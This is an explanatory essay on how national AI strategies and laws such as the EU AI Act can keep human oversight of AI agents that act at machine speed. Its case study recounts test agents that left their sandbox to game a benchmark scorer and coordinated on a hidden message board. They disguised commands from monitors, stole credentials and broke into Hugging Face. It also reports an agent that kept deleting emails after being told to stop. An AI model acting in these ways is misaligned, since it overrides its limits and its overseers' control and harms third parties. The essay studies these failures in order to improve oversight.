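# How a national AI strategy can govern systems that act faster than human oversight can follow

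## What a national AI strategy can do, and what human oversight means

A national AI strategy is a published plan in which a government sets out its aims for artificial intelligence (AI), the money it will spend, the bodies it will create or enlarge, and the laws it intends to propose. Much of the usual content concerns investment. *Strategising AI at the National Level*, from Singapore's Civil Service College, which trains officials, notes that such plans commonly explain how a country will put money into AI where it already has an advantage. But governments now also face AI systems that act by themselves. Such a system may buy goods, change files or cut a computer off from a network, and it may do so too quickly or too often for anyone to check the actions before they take effect. The usual safeguard is to have a person approve or supervise the actions, which depends on that person having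 enough time.

### A plan and its instruments

A national AI strategy does not bind anyone outside government. When the Prime Minister of Canada, Mark Carney, launched the country's current strategy in June 2026, his office said it "will introduce new legislation, investments, and programs" over five years. Each of those still needs its own decision, and Parliament may reject them or never vote on them. When the Government of Canada (2022) launched the second phase of its earlier strategy in June 2022, it pointed to a bill, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act, that would have required organisations to identify and reduce harms from high-impact AI systems. The bill lapsed in January 2025, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie (2026), but the strategy continued, with research funding scheduled until 2031.

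A law creates duties that a court can enforce. A regulation usually means the more detailed rules that ministers or an agency issue under powers granted by a law, although the European Union also calls some full laws regulations, including its AI Act. A technical standard is a specification that experts agree on in a standards body, and firms follow it voluntarily unless a law or contract obliges them to. *Resilience Meets Autonomy* (Sharma and Pursiainen, 2026), a study of AI in power grids, transport and other critical infrastructure, points out that standards are less binding than regulation but often more precise. One of its examples, from the International Organization for Standardization, covers whether people can observe an AI system, take back control from it and verify that they can. A law could require that a system remain interruptible, with a standard setting the number of seconds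 an interruption may take.

A company policy is a firm's own rule, such as requiring its software to ask before deleting a file, and the firm can change it overnight. The Government of Canada's *Why artificial intelligence matters* describes something in between, a voluntary code of conduct that the government encourages organisations to apply when they develop or manage general-purpose generative AI.

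A strategy can direct six main instruments, and Canada supplies an example of each:

- Legislation: the Government of Canada, in *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), announces new privacy and online safety laws.
- Public procurement: the same plan makes the government an "anchor customer" for Canadian AI firms, meaning a large and dependable early buyer.
- Standards: the 2021 federal budget gave the Standards Council of Canada $8.6 million for work on AI standards.
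- Funding: the 2017 budget put $125 million into AI research and training.
- Institutions: the 2026 plan adds $50 million for the Canadian AI Safety Institute, a state body that studies AI risks and evaluates AI models.
- Diplomacy: Canada and Germany have formed a Sovereign Technology Alliance to cooperate on AI.

Procurement deserves more attention than it tends to get, because a purchase contract can serve as a guardrail. Without waiting for a new AI law, a ministry buying an AI system can insist that its own staff be able to stop the system within a stated time. The OECD's *Governing with Artificial Intelligence* lists procurement under "enablers", alongside data and skills, and has a separate heading for "guardrails".

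A government may have instruments that it does not use or that do not fit its aims. *Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (Azin and Zandhessami, 2025) compared between 15 and 20 strategies to see where the means of implementation match the stated objectives and where they do not. A government may also choose not to use an instrument. On the day Canada's 2026 plan appeared, the law professor Michael Geist noted in *AI for All, Details to Follow* (2026) that the government had no plans for AI-specific regulation.

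### Why governments renew their strategies

Governments rewrite these plans when their aims or the technology change. Canada, which claims to have launched the first funded national AI strategy, has done so twice. The 2017 version paid to attract, train and keep researchers. The second phase, with $443.8 million from the 2021 budget, shifted towards business use and standards, according to the Government of Canada's *Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy*. That phase was to run until 2031, but in September 2025 the Government of Canada (2025) called for a new strategy, citing new technological capabilities and "profound geopolitical shifts".

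The renewal of Canada's AI strategy was due at the end of 2026, but Evan Solomon, the minister responsible, moved it forward by a year because Canada "can't afford to wait", as BetaKit's *Canada will update AI strategy a year ahead of schedule* (2025) reported. He later told a parliamentary committee that it would come "in the new year", according to Global News. It came out in June 2026, ahead of the original date, but took more than eight months despite the stated urgency.

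### What an AI agent is

Suppose someone asks for a train ticket to Montréal for Friday. A chatbot gives likely departures, a rough price and advice on where to book, but the person still has to book the ticket. An AI agent opens the railway's website, compares fares, fills in the passenger's name, pays with a stored card and saves the receipt.

An AI agent is an AI system that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal without a person approving each one. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal article on how to halt such systems, distinguishes agents by their direct access to tools such as browsers, file systems and outside services, so that an agent "does not merely describe an action but takes it". People already use agents for web searches, software development and online purchases, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026).

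Most current agents combine a language model, the same kind of AI that drives a chatbot, with software that runs the model in a cycle. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides the cycle into three steps: gather context, take an action, and observe the outcome. If an agent is booking a train ticket and the railway's website rejects the payment, the agent reads the error message and may try a later train or a different card, even though nobody specified that step beforehand.

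An agent's action space is the set of things it can do, which its tools determine. Its autonomy is how far it goes without outside direction, and *How are AI agents used?* (2026) argues that this depends on how people configure the agent, not on which tools it has. For example, someone can configure the ticket agent to pause before every payment or to pay without pausing, using the same card. The amount of human oversight therefore depends partly on how someone chooses to configure the agent, and a government can attach conditions to that choice.

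An agent's mistakes can also be hard to spot when each action is reviewed separately. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) recounts a trial in which the AI company Anthropic let its model Claude run a small office vending machine. Claude repeatedly sold novelty metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked for them, and within a month the business had lost a small sum. A supervisor who saw only one discount at a time might well have approved them all. A later version, with better models and a second agent as "CEO", did much better in Anthropic's own offices but then lost more than $1,000 at the *Wall Street Journal*.

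### Four arrangements for human oversight

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) defines human oversight roughly as the ways people monitor, check, intervene in or override an automated system. It traces the phrase "human in the loop" to three fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent accidents, in autonomous weapons to authorise consequential actions, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training. These different origins help explain why people use the phrase so loosely.

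Sharma and Pursiainen distinguish four arrangements. A hypothetical example shows how they differ. At three in the morning, a hospital's security software detects that a laptop may carry ransomware, a malicious program that locks files until the owner pays. The software can isolate the laptop by cutting it off from the hospital's network.

| Arrangement | What the person does | What happens to the laptop |
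|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action before it happens | The software sends a request and waits. The laptop stays connected until the analyst on duty agrees. |
| On the loop | Watches, and can halt or override | The software isolates the laptop at once and reports it on the analyst's screen. She can reconnect it. |
| Out of the loop | Takes no part while the system runs | The software isolates the laptop. Staff find out from a log, or when a nurse cannot sign in. |
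| In command | Sets goals, limits and thresholds in advance | The head of security decided months ago that the software may isolate up to 20 staff laptops an hour, may never touch intensive-care machines, and must call the analyst in any other case. This laptop is within the limits, so the software isolates it. |

Sharma and Pursiainen regard the distinction between a person "in" the loop and a person "on" the loop as the crucial one. If the analyst has fallen asleep, a system with a person in the loop does nothing and the ransomware may spread, whereas a system with a person on the loop goes ahead, rightly or wrongly. Whoever chooses between these arrangements is deciding whether the hospital would rather risk failing to act or acting wrongly.

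The line between "out of the loop" and "in command" is less sharp, because in both cases no one takes part when the software acts at three in the morning. Sharma and Pursiainen describe even fully automated systems as running inside predefined safety constraints. "In command" adds an accountable person who decided what the software may do without approval (its action envelope) and when it must hand a case over, and who can revise both. An organization can also combine the four arrangements. The hospital could let the software isolate laptops on its own, require approval for anything near intensive care, and keep the head of security in command of the whole system.

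The military uses the same words in a narrower sense. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), the US directive on autonomous weapons treats a weapon as having a human in the loop if it engages only targets that an operator has selected. Certain "fire and forget" missiles therefore qualify, because a person chose the target, even though the missile completes the attack using autonomous functions. Operators on the loop can monitor and halt an engagement. A weapon with the human out of the loop selects and engages targets without further intervention. The directive does not apply to cyberspace capabilities, so these definitions do not settle what oversight a military counterpart of the hospital's software would need.

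Official texts can also call for human oversight without specifying the arrangement. The EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them, but Sharma and Pursiainen interpret it as not forbidding fully automated operation. The US directive asks for "appropriate levels of human judgment", and the Congressional Research Service stresses that this does not mean manual control of the weapon. A strategy that promises human oversight without specifying its form leaves the main choice open.

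### Three meanings of "faster than oversight"

People who say that AI outruns oversight may mean three different things, and the remedies differ.

A single action may be too quick for a person to intervene. Sharma and Pursiainen give the example of an electricity grid in which software balances loads within milliseconds to prevent a cascade of failures, and people are "physically too slow to act". Hiring more operators would not help, because the event would be over before any of them could respond. People can instead decide beforehand what the software may do, and they can examine or repair the result later.

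There may also be too many actions to review, even if a person could comfortably judge any one of them. If the hospital's software proposed 2,000 isolations in a night and each took three minutes to assess, the analyst would face 100 hours of work before morning. Mitchell and colleagues describe this as normal for people who use agents, because intermediate actions and outputs pile up faster than anyone can meaningfully review them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) goes further and treats approval of every action as impossible once agents carry out long, complex chains of actions. Besides approval and live monitoring, it lists other forms of oversight, including batch review, in which people examine many actions together, and AI-assisted oversight. Extra staff help with volume until their cost exceeds the value of the automation.

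A system acts at machine speed when it takes actions so quickly, or in such numbers, that people cannot review them before they take effect. This is the central difficulty for a strategy that relies on human oversight.

The remaining meaning is that technology may change faster than governments can legislate. The EU's AI Act is the standard example. According to Gardhouse and colleagues, it was proposed in April 2021 and entered into force in August 2024, and the EU has since postponed its duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028. For some systems, then, the duties will take effect more than seven years after the Act was proposed. Agents have come into wide use since the proposal. The Act's broad definition of an AI system still covers most of them, but many do not count as high-risk. Gardhouse and colleagues also argue that the Act's drafters assumed systems would have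 clear boundaries and fairly stable risks.

This slower mismatch determines how often a government must revise its strategy, not whether an analyst can stop a program at three in the morning. Researchers cited in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* estimated that the complexity of the software tasks agents can complete doubles about every seven months. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the UK AI Security Institute (May 2026) estimated that a related measure doubles closer to every four months. Canada launched the second phase of its strategy in 2022 and that phase's successor in 2026. At the slower rate, task complexity would double almost seven times in those four years.

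## The gap between machine action and human response, in numbers

A person can prevent or undo the harm from an AI agent's action only if the response as a whole takes less time than the harm allows:

detection time + decision time + time to act < time budget

Detection time runs from the action until somebody who can respond knows that something is wrong. Decision time covers working out what has happened and choosing what to do, including any wait for a busy colleague or for permission. Time to act is how long the response takes to work, such as the minutes needed to cancel a stolen password on every machine that accepts it. The time budget runs from the action until nobody can prevent or undo its harm. Because the budget starts at the action, a security team that responds within ten minutes of an alarm still fails if the alarm comes a day late.

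The table applies the condition to three cases with very different time budgets. All the figures are illustrative assumptions except the 13 hours, which comes from a real intrusion described below.

| | Mistaken market order | Network intrusion | Wrongly refused housing benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time budget | 1 millisecond, until the exchange completes the trade | 13 hours, until the intruder controls the wider network | 30 days, until the rent is due |
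| Detection | 1 second | 2 hours | 10 days |
| Decision | 3 seconds | 1 hour | 60 days |
| Time to act | 1 second | 1 hour | 5 days |
| Total | 5 seconds | 4 hours | 75 days |
| In time? | No | Yes | No |

As with the power grid, extra staff would not help with the market order, but the exchange could allow more time to respond. If its rules let it cancel an obviously mistaken trade within half an hour, a five-second human response is fast enough.

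Oversight of the benefit claim fails for a different reason. Software may have refused the claim in under a second, but the family had a month before the harm became serious, and the appeal took two months. Slowing the software down would not help the family, but a faster appeal would. The software's speed still matters because it can refuse 10,000 claims in one night, and the appeals then arrive together.

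### How many reviewers it takes

The number of reviewers needed at any moment is the number of actions per hour multiplied by the hours each review takes. In September 2026, Anthropic reported 30,000 agents on one of its internal platforms. If each agent takes 60 actions an hour and a person can judge an action in 30 seconds, the agents produce 1.8 million actions an hour, and reviewing them all takes 15,000 people at any moment, day or night. With 40-hour weeks, that means employing about 63,000 people, before allowing for holidays and sickness.

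The assumptions are rough, but the conclusion does not depend much on them. If each review took only 10 seconds, the platform would still need 5,000 reviewers working at once.

If people review one action in 1,000, 15 reviewers are enough. A random sample of that size gives a good estimate of how often agents make mistakes, and it will probably catch a fault that recurs thousands of times. But it will miss a single harmful action 999 times in 1,000. Reviewers could look at the most suspicious actions instead, but software would have to select them, and it would also flag harmless ones.

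### What happens when reviewers are nearly always busy

Having enough reviewers on average does not guarantee a quick answer, because cases do not arrive evenly. The simplest model of a queue has one reviewer who takes cases in order. The cases arrive at random, and some take longer than others. Over the long run,

mean time in the system = 1 / (service rate − arrival rate)

where the time includes both the wait and the review itself. Suppose that the reviewer can clear 120 cases an hour. If 108 arrive each hour, the mean time is 1/12 of an hour, or 5 minutes. If 118.8 arrive, it is 1/1.2 of an hour, or 50 minutes. Arrivals have risen by 10% and the delay has grown tenfold, although each review still takes 30 seconds on average.

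This happens because a reviewer cannot save idle time for later. Five quiet minutes at ten o'clock don't help with the rush at eleven, and a reviewer who is busy 99% of the time has hardly any quiet minutes in which to clear a backlog. At 120 or more arrivals an hour, the queue has no stable average length and tends to keep growing.

This delay is part of decision time. If the harm becomes irreversible after 30 minutes and everything else happens instantly, then under the same model the answer comes too late in about one case in 400 at the lower arrival rate and in about 55% of cases at the higher one. Answers stay prompt at the lower rate because the reviewer is idle for a tenth of the day, though a manager may see that idle time as overstaffing. Real security alerts are even harder to staff for than the formula suggests, because one incident can set off many at once.

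### The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Both companies later published detailed accounts, and outside researchers examined the agents' records, so the case gives real values for the time condition.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a test of whether an agent can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI ran it in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet and the company's other systems, and had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model drove most of the activity, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model, also took part. The test has 898 tasks, 198 of which no model had ever solved. Agents stuck on these tasks looked for other ways to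 score and found flaws in an internal server that supplied them with software. They used the server to reach the internet and to exchange messages, although OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another.

Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI studying the records for *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Two of them are from METR, an organisation that evaluates what AI agents can do, and one is from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board, out of tens of thousands that OpenAI had launched. Within a few hours of the first message, more than 50 agents had joined and sent over a thousand messages. By the end of 13 July, the total exceeded 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents had taken part in the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers took no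 payment, but they accepted free use of OpenAI's models, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from what they published.

Hugging Face's *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026) reconstructs the attack from the target's side. Its summary, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026), covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 UTC on 13 July. The count includes only actions that Hugging Face could recover, and the earliest took place on other firms' systems. The agents opened five customer datasets, all apparently connected with the test, and did not affect any other models or datasets that customers use. OpenAI found that the agents had gone further inside Hugging Face, obtaining production passwords and keys, running code on 41 machines and downloading four private code repositories.

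The two investigations differ on the agents' goal. Hugging Face believes they were trying to steal the test's solutions, while Wijk and colleagues think the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked.

The table lists the agents' actions alongside the human responses. The dates and times come from OpenAI's report, except for the end of the intrusion, which comes from Hugging Face, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

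| Date in 2026 (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12–26 May | Began leaving one another messages, then reached the internet | An internal OpenAI team saw some of this activity |
| 27 June | Probed OpenAI's research network | A monitoring tool raised an alert. Staff traced it to the test, and on-call responders advised that they did not need to stop the run |
| 4–5 July | Overloaded the internal server until it failed | Staff found that agents had taken control of the server, took it offline and rebuilt it. Tests resumed on 7 July |
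| 8 July | Reached the internet again and set up a new message board | Nobody stopped them |
| 11 July | Obtained Hugging Face credentials at 04:38 and ran their first command on its machines at 16:07 | Nobody stopped them |
| 12 July | Gained administrator-level access to several groups of Hugging Face machines | Nobody stopped them |
| 13 July | Took their last recorded action there at 14:14 | Hugging Face's security team cut off network access |
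| 16–17 July | | Hugging Face disclosed the attack without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI contacted it as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data |
| 19 July | Broke further into OpenAI's own systems | A monitoring tool raised an alert at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37 |
| 20–21 July | | OpenAI connected its agents with the attack, told Hugging Face and then the public. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model |

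### Where the time went

According to OpenAI, the agents took under 13 hours to get from running a command on one Hugging Face machine to administrator-level access across several groups of machines. Hugging Face had that long to contain the intrusion to a small part of its network. It may have had less than seven hours, because according to noze's summary, a single stolen credential gave access to several groups of machines at 22:43 on 11 July, less than seven hours after the first command. Hugging Face ended the intrusion about 46 hours after that command, which is more than three times even the 13-hour figure.

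Other harms in the same attack left much less time to respond. On the morning of 11 July, the agents posted Hugging Face credentials on their message board 26 minutes after first extracting them. To keep them from hundreds of other agents, someone would have had to notice the theft and revoke the credentials within those 26 minutes.

But Hugging Face does not seem to have spent most of the 46 hours fighting a fast opponent. Several of its security tools produced signals during the attack, noze reports, but the company failed to raise their priority and nobody connected them in time. The attack also fell on a weekend. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says AI-assisted detection eventually connected the signals. It lists among the company's fixes an alert that reaches a responder "in minutes, any day of the week", which suggests that urgent alerts had not always done so before.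 The agents also gave staff little to notice. Adrien Carreira, who helped write Hugging Face's technical account, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" but was finding out what it could do. At OpenAI, by contrast, staff discovered how far the agents had got into the internal server only after it crashed.

OpenAI responded far more slowly than Hugging Face. It began stopping the tests eight days after its agents had first run a command on Hugging Face's machines, and six days after the intrusion had ended. The alert that prompted this concerned the agents' activity inside OpenAI's own systems, and staff connected it to Hugging Face only the next day. Hugging Face had already reported the hack to the FBI by the time OpenAI alerted it, according to sources who spoke to Reuters for The Straits Times' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*. An OpenAI spokeswoman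 said that the article contained several inaccuracies but did not identify them. OpenAI's report, published a month later, confirms that the company learned of its role only after Hugging Face had publicly disclosed the hack.

Speed mattered more on 19 July. Responders began shutting down the tests five and a half hours after the alert, which might be respectable for an ordinary investigation. In that time the agents used stolen credentials to read 956 stored passwords, keys and similar secrets, took control of an underlying machine and created an administrator account. An agent solved its assigned task at 17:34, three minutes before the shutdowns began.

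A small team could have kept up with the volume of the attack. The 17,600 recovered actions average about 163 an hour, or one every 22 seconds. At 30 seconds per action, two people on duty could have looked at all of them on an average day. The busiest day would have taken three people, with 7,677 actions by noze's figures, up from 1,135 the day before. At 30 seconds per message, about five people reading around the clock could have kept up with the message board. OpenAI could easily have afforded them, but the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not yet know there was a message board worth reading.

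The relevant records were hard to find among everything else and hard to understand. Four people familiar with OpenAI's practices told Reuters that the company often runs several tests at once, which generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. Thirty seconds would also have been too short for many of the actions, because the agents had encoded much of their traffic. According to noze, a simple search of the logs found only a quarter of the secrets the agents had taken.

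Even after the attack was known, people could not read the material without AI help. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 very long transcripts and delegated much of the analysis to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable. They found that agents in roughly 7% of the transcripts had successfully disguised one command as another, all on a small scale. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed changed the logs that ultimately reach its monitors. Hugging Face also used AI models to reconstruct the attack, and did in hours what it says would usually take days. It lost some time at the start because the safety filters on commercial models rejected its requests, which contained real attack commands, so it switched to a model it could run on its own machines.

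A random sample of one action in 1,000 would have been more likely to include part of this attack than it is to include a single harmful act. It would have drawn about 18 of the 17,600 actions. At the average rate, the first would have turned up after about six hours, on 9 July, two days before the agents broke into Hugging Face. It is much less certain that a reviewer would have recognised one encoded command as part of an attack.

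People also had warnings well before July but did not act on them, or did not act strongly enough. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) pointed this out when OpenAI's report appeared. On 27 June the monitoring tool detected the activity, and staff correctly traced it to the test. They had two weeks to intervene but mistakenly let the run continue. On 5 July staff did act, but they treated the problem as a compromised server and repaired it. When the tests resumed two days later, the agents found another way out in about a day.

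The earliest activity against Hugging Face went unnoticed for much longer. In September an independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, found evidence that OpenAI's agents had taken over two Hugging Face user accounts and sent the company's servers unusually formatted files as early as 13 May. *OpenAI's rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses*, in The Straits Times, reports that other researchers who reviewed the evidence thought the agents were looking for a way in, though nothing showed they had found one. OpenAI had disclosed part of that day's activity in August, but the account takeovers and probing appear to have stayed hidden for about four months. Wiedermann-Moeller argues that catching them in May could have prevented the July attack.

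OpenAI estimates that the monitoring system it has since deployed would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face, but it made that estimate already knowing what to look for. A day would have been enough to stop the tests if whoever received the alert had decided differently from the responders on 27 June.

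## Why human approval fails under speed and volume

OpenAI's responders investigated an accurate alert on 27 June and let the tests continue, which shows that a person can review a warning without preventing anything. Human approval can protect people only if the reviewer has evidence of what the action will do, enough time to judge it, the authority to refuse, and a way to enforce the refusal.

These conditions resemble what lawyers and engineers call meaningful human control, a phrase a campaign group introduced in 2013 in the debate over autonomous weapons. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe it as control by people who understand the system, can intervene, answer for the result, and make choices that shape the outcome. If a doctor disputes an AI diagnosis, for example, the system has to let her correct it and then use the correction.

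People who are asked to approve an AI system's actions often get too little information to judge them. A coding agent, which writes and runs software for its user, may ask permission before it runs a command. Most such requests in commercial products show only the raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of "python3 setup.py", which looks routine but runs whatever code the file contains. The user would have to read the file to know what she is approving, and she might do that once but hardly 200 times in an afternoon. Checking the finished program instead doesn't solve the problem, because an agent can open private files or install extra software while it works without leaving a trace in the code it delivers.

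Machine speed leaves reviewers too little time, and their authority is harder to measure than their time. A reviewer may have full authority to refuse, but each refusal delays work that her employer bought the agent to speed up. Her manager sees the delay but not the accident she prevented. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), which examines how software practitioners make these decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust.

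Refusing a request may also change very little. One practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* turned down several requests, but the agent continued with another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it was still within the intended limit. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) describes a worse case, in which a safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting". The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued when she told it to stop. Her instruction was only text for the agent to interpret, and no separate software enforced it.

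### What attentive people miss

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice against one's own evidence, or to stop looking for problems because the machine has raised no alarm. *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999) tested both forms with students in a simulated flight task. Some students had only the instruments, while others also had a computer aid that monitored the instruments and was usually right. When the aid failed to mention a problem, students with the aid caught it about 59% of the time, compared with 97% for students without the aid. When the aid recommended the wrong action, students followed it about two times in three, even though reliable instruments in front of them showed that it was wrong.

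Attention also declines during long watches. Mackworth (1948), in *The breakdown of vigilance during prolonged visual search*, had volunteers watch a pointer move around a blank dial for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. They missed about 16% of them in the first half-hour and more than a quarter after that. Someone supervising an AI agent whose actions are nearly all harmless has a similar job, though a harmful action may look much like the harmless ones.

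In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) studied this by asking 36 people who knew at least basic Python to complete six small programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two of the tasks. In two others it had a fault that made the automatic checks fail, and in the remaining two it had a silent fault, which the checks did not reveal. The researchers had told all participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

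The participants usually noticed the faults that made the checks fail, but they fixed only 28 of the 71 that did not. In 34 of the 43 cases where one of these silent faults remained, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five. An employer could not have relied on these reviewers to say whether they had checked properly, even if they answered sincerely.

They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those where they did not. This does not prove that more time would have helped them resolve the others, since finding a fault gives people a reason to keep working. But even 5.8 minutes is more than ten times the 30 seconds per action assumed in the staffing calculation for Anthropic's 30,000 agents.

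Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent faults and beginners 17%, though only seven participants were advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent faults that came in the task right after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. These groups are small and the tasks differed in difficulty, so the size of the drop is uncertain, but it fits Mackworth's finding that people lose vigilance when nothing happens.

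### Approval fatigue

Approval fatigue sets in when people receive so many requests that they start approving them without reading them. Coding agents provide the best data, because they have sent permission requests to large numbers of people for more than a year.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its permission requests. That figure proves little by itself, since most of the requests are probably harmless and should be approved. Users also reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, which is more revealing. They may simply want the job done differently, but they must have read at least some of the plan.

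Anthropic also reported an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Each session included one clearly dangerous command in place of an ordinary request, with no risk that it would run. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, compared with about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. An automatic check stopped 89% of the same commands, so most contained enough information for software to recognise the danger.

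There are reasons to be careful with these numbers. The testers were not working on their own projects and had little to lose, so they may have been less attentive than programmers protecting their own files. Anthropic also published the results to justify its decision to let the automatic check replace most permission requests. But approval would look like a strong safeguard only if the testers were very unrepresentative. If real users rejected dangerous commands four times as often, they would still approve almost half of them.

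Many users turn off permission requests. A quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code start with them switched off, and 62% of users have at some point either used that setting or told the agent not to ask again about system commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports, from an earlier Anthropic study, that new users let the agent run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions and that experienced users grant it more freedom. According to *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), experienced users also interrupt their agents more often. Some of them may have moved from approving each action to watching the work as a whole, which is not necessarily worse oversight.

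Smaller studies by other researchers suggest the same. Of the 16 people questioned for *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), three said they read permission requests carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that weaknesses in user review had contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the request had not explained enough; some cases involved both. Because the study covered only reported problems, its figures do not show how often letting an agent act without asking leads to harm.

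People do better when the requests are few and easy to understand. Yan asked people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of emails, travel and shopping. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. The 34 participants who had to approve every action read plain-language descriptions and blocked about 60% of the seven. Anthropic's testers did far worse, although the people and the actions were too different for a direct comparison. Still, 12 of the 34 let the agent permanently delete an old work timesheet, and 30 let it make an unrequested call to the airport. Even people who read a request may approve an unnecessary action if it looks helpful.

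Since 14 August 2026, new Claude Code sessions on several of Anthropic's plans have used the automatic check by default. Users can change the setting, and Enterprise customers initially had to opt in. For many users, the default has changed from approving actions themselves to letting software decide which ones need their attention. No government had to approve this change, and a strategy that promises a human in the loop would not by itself reverse it.

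### What Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires high-risk systems to be designed for human oversight. These include systems that employers use to select job applicants or that courts use to help apply the law. The oversight must match the system's risks, autonomy and setting. The provider develops the system and puts it on the market. It can build the necessary oversight measures into the system or specify measures for the deployer, the organisation that uses it.

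Article 14 also lists what the system must enable the person overseeing it to do, "as appropriate and proportionate":

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves unexpectedly
- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name
- interpret the system's output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or similar procedure that brings it to a halt in a safe state

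Article 14 of the EU AI Act comes closest to requiring human approval of each action in its rule on remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police, migration and border uses. This is a sensible precaution, but two people who trust the same software may make the same mistake.

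Article 26 of the EU AI Act requires deployers to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act addresses evidence, authority and the ability to intervene, but it does much less to ensure that reviewers have enough time. Article 14 sets no minimum review time and no maximum number of cases per reviewer, so an organisation could train its staff well and then give them 1,000 decisions an hour to review.

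Knowing about automation bias may not be enough to overcome it either. After the first three tasks, Dissanayake and colleagues showed participants how their solutions had performed. The share of silent faults they resolved then rose from 28% to 51%, but their confidence barely changed. Showing reviewers their own mistakes may help them catch more, though the gain could also come from practice. The participants were still poor at judging when they had missed something.

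These duties do not yet apply to high-risk systems. They have been postponed until 2 December 2027 for systems that count as high-risk because of their use, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already need safety approval, such as machinery.

Gardhouse and colleagues doubt that Article 14 will work for agents even then. An agent's speed makes it hard for overseers to follow and correct it, especially when it starts other agents. A person using the stop function needs to know when to press it, and an automatic trigger works only if someone has anticipated the danger. Reversing an agent's work also requires a safe earlier state to return to. An agent can restore the old version of a document it has edited, but stopping it will not retrieve a document it has already sent to a competitor.

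Gardhouse and colleagues also find a gap between designing oversight and carrying it out. The provider must build in or specify the measures, but the Act does not clearly oblige the deployer to put complex ones into practice. The deployer has to follow the instructions for use and monitor the system, which they regard as too weak a duty for the organisation closest to the agent's actions. The agent's provider may also know too little about the underlying model, often another company's product, to explain its behaviour to an overseer. These arguments concern agents that qualify as high-risk, and Article 14 imposes no duty for the many that do not.

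### When the human takes the blame

Requiring human review can do harm even if everyone obeys the rule. Suppose a benefits agency buys software that recommends refusing certain claims, and the law requires an official to confirm each refusal. The agency gives one official 400 cases a day, which leaves her 72 seconds for each. She sees a score and a short summary, and her manager questions her if she disagrees with the software too often. If an audit finds a year later that the software misread the incomes of part-time workers, the agency can reply that a trained official confirmed every decision.

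In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) surveyed 41 policies that prescribe human oversight and found that they require people to do things that, on the available evidence, they cannot do reliably. The policies also give governments a reason to adopt software they might otherwise have rejected as faulty or too controversial. In the example, the agency might never have bought the software if it could not have pointed to the official.

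The requirement also moves responsibility onto her. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone". The official absorbs the blame and protects the agency and its supplier, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash and protects the passengers. She could have caught an occasional odd case but had no realistic chance of discovering a systematic error by reading one summary at a time.

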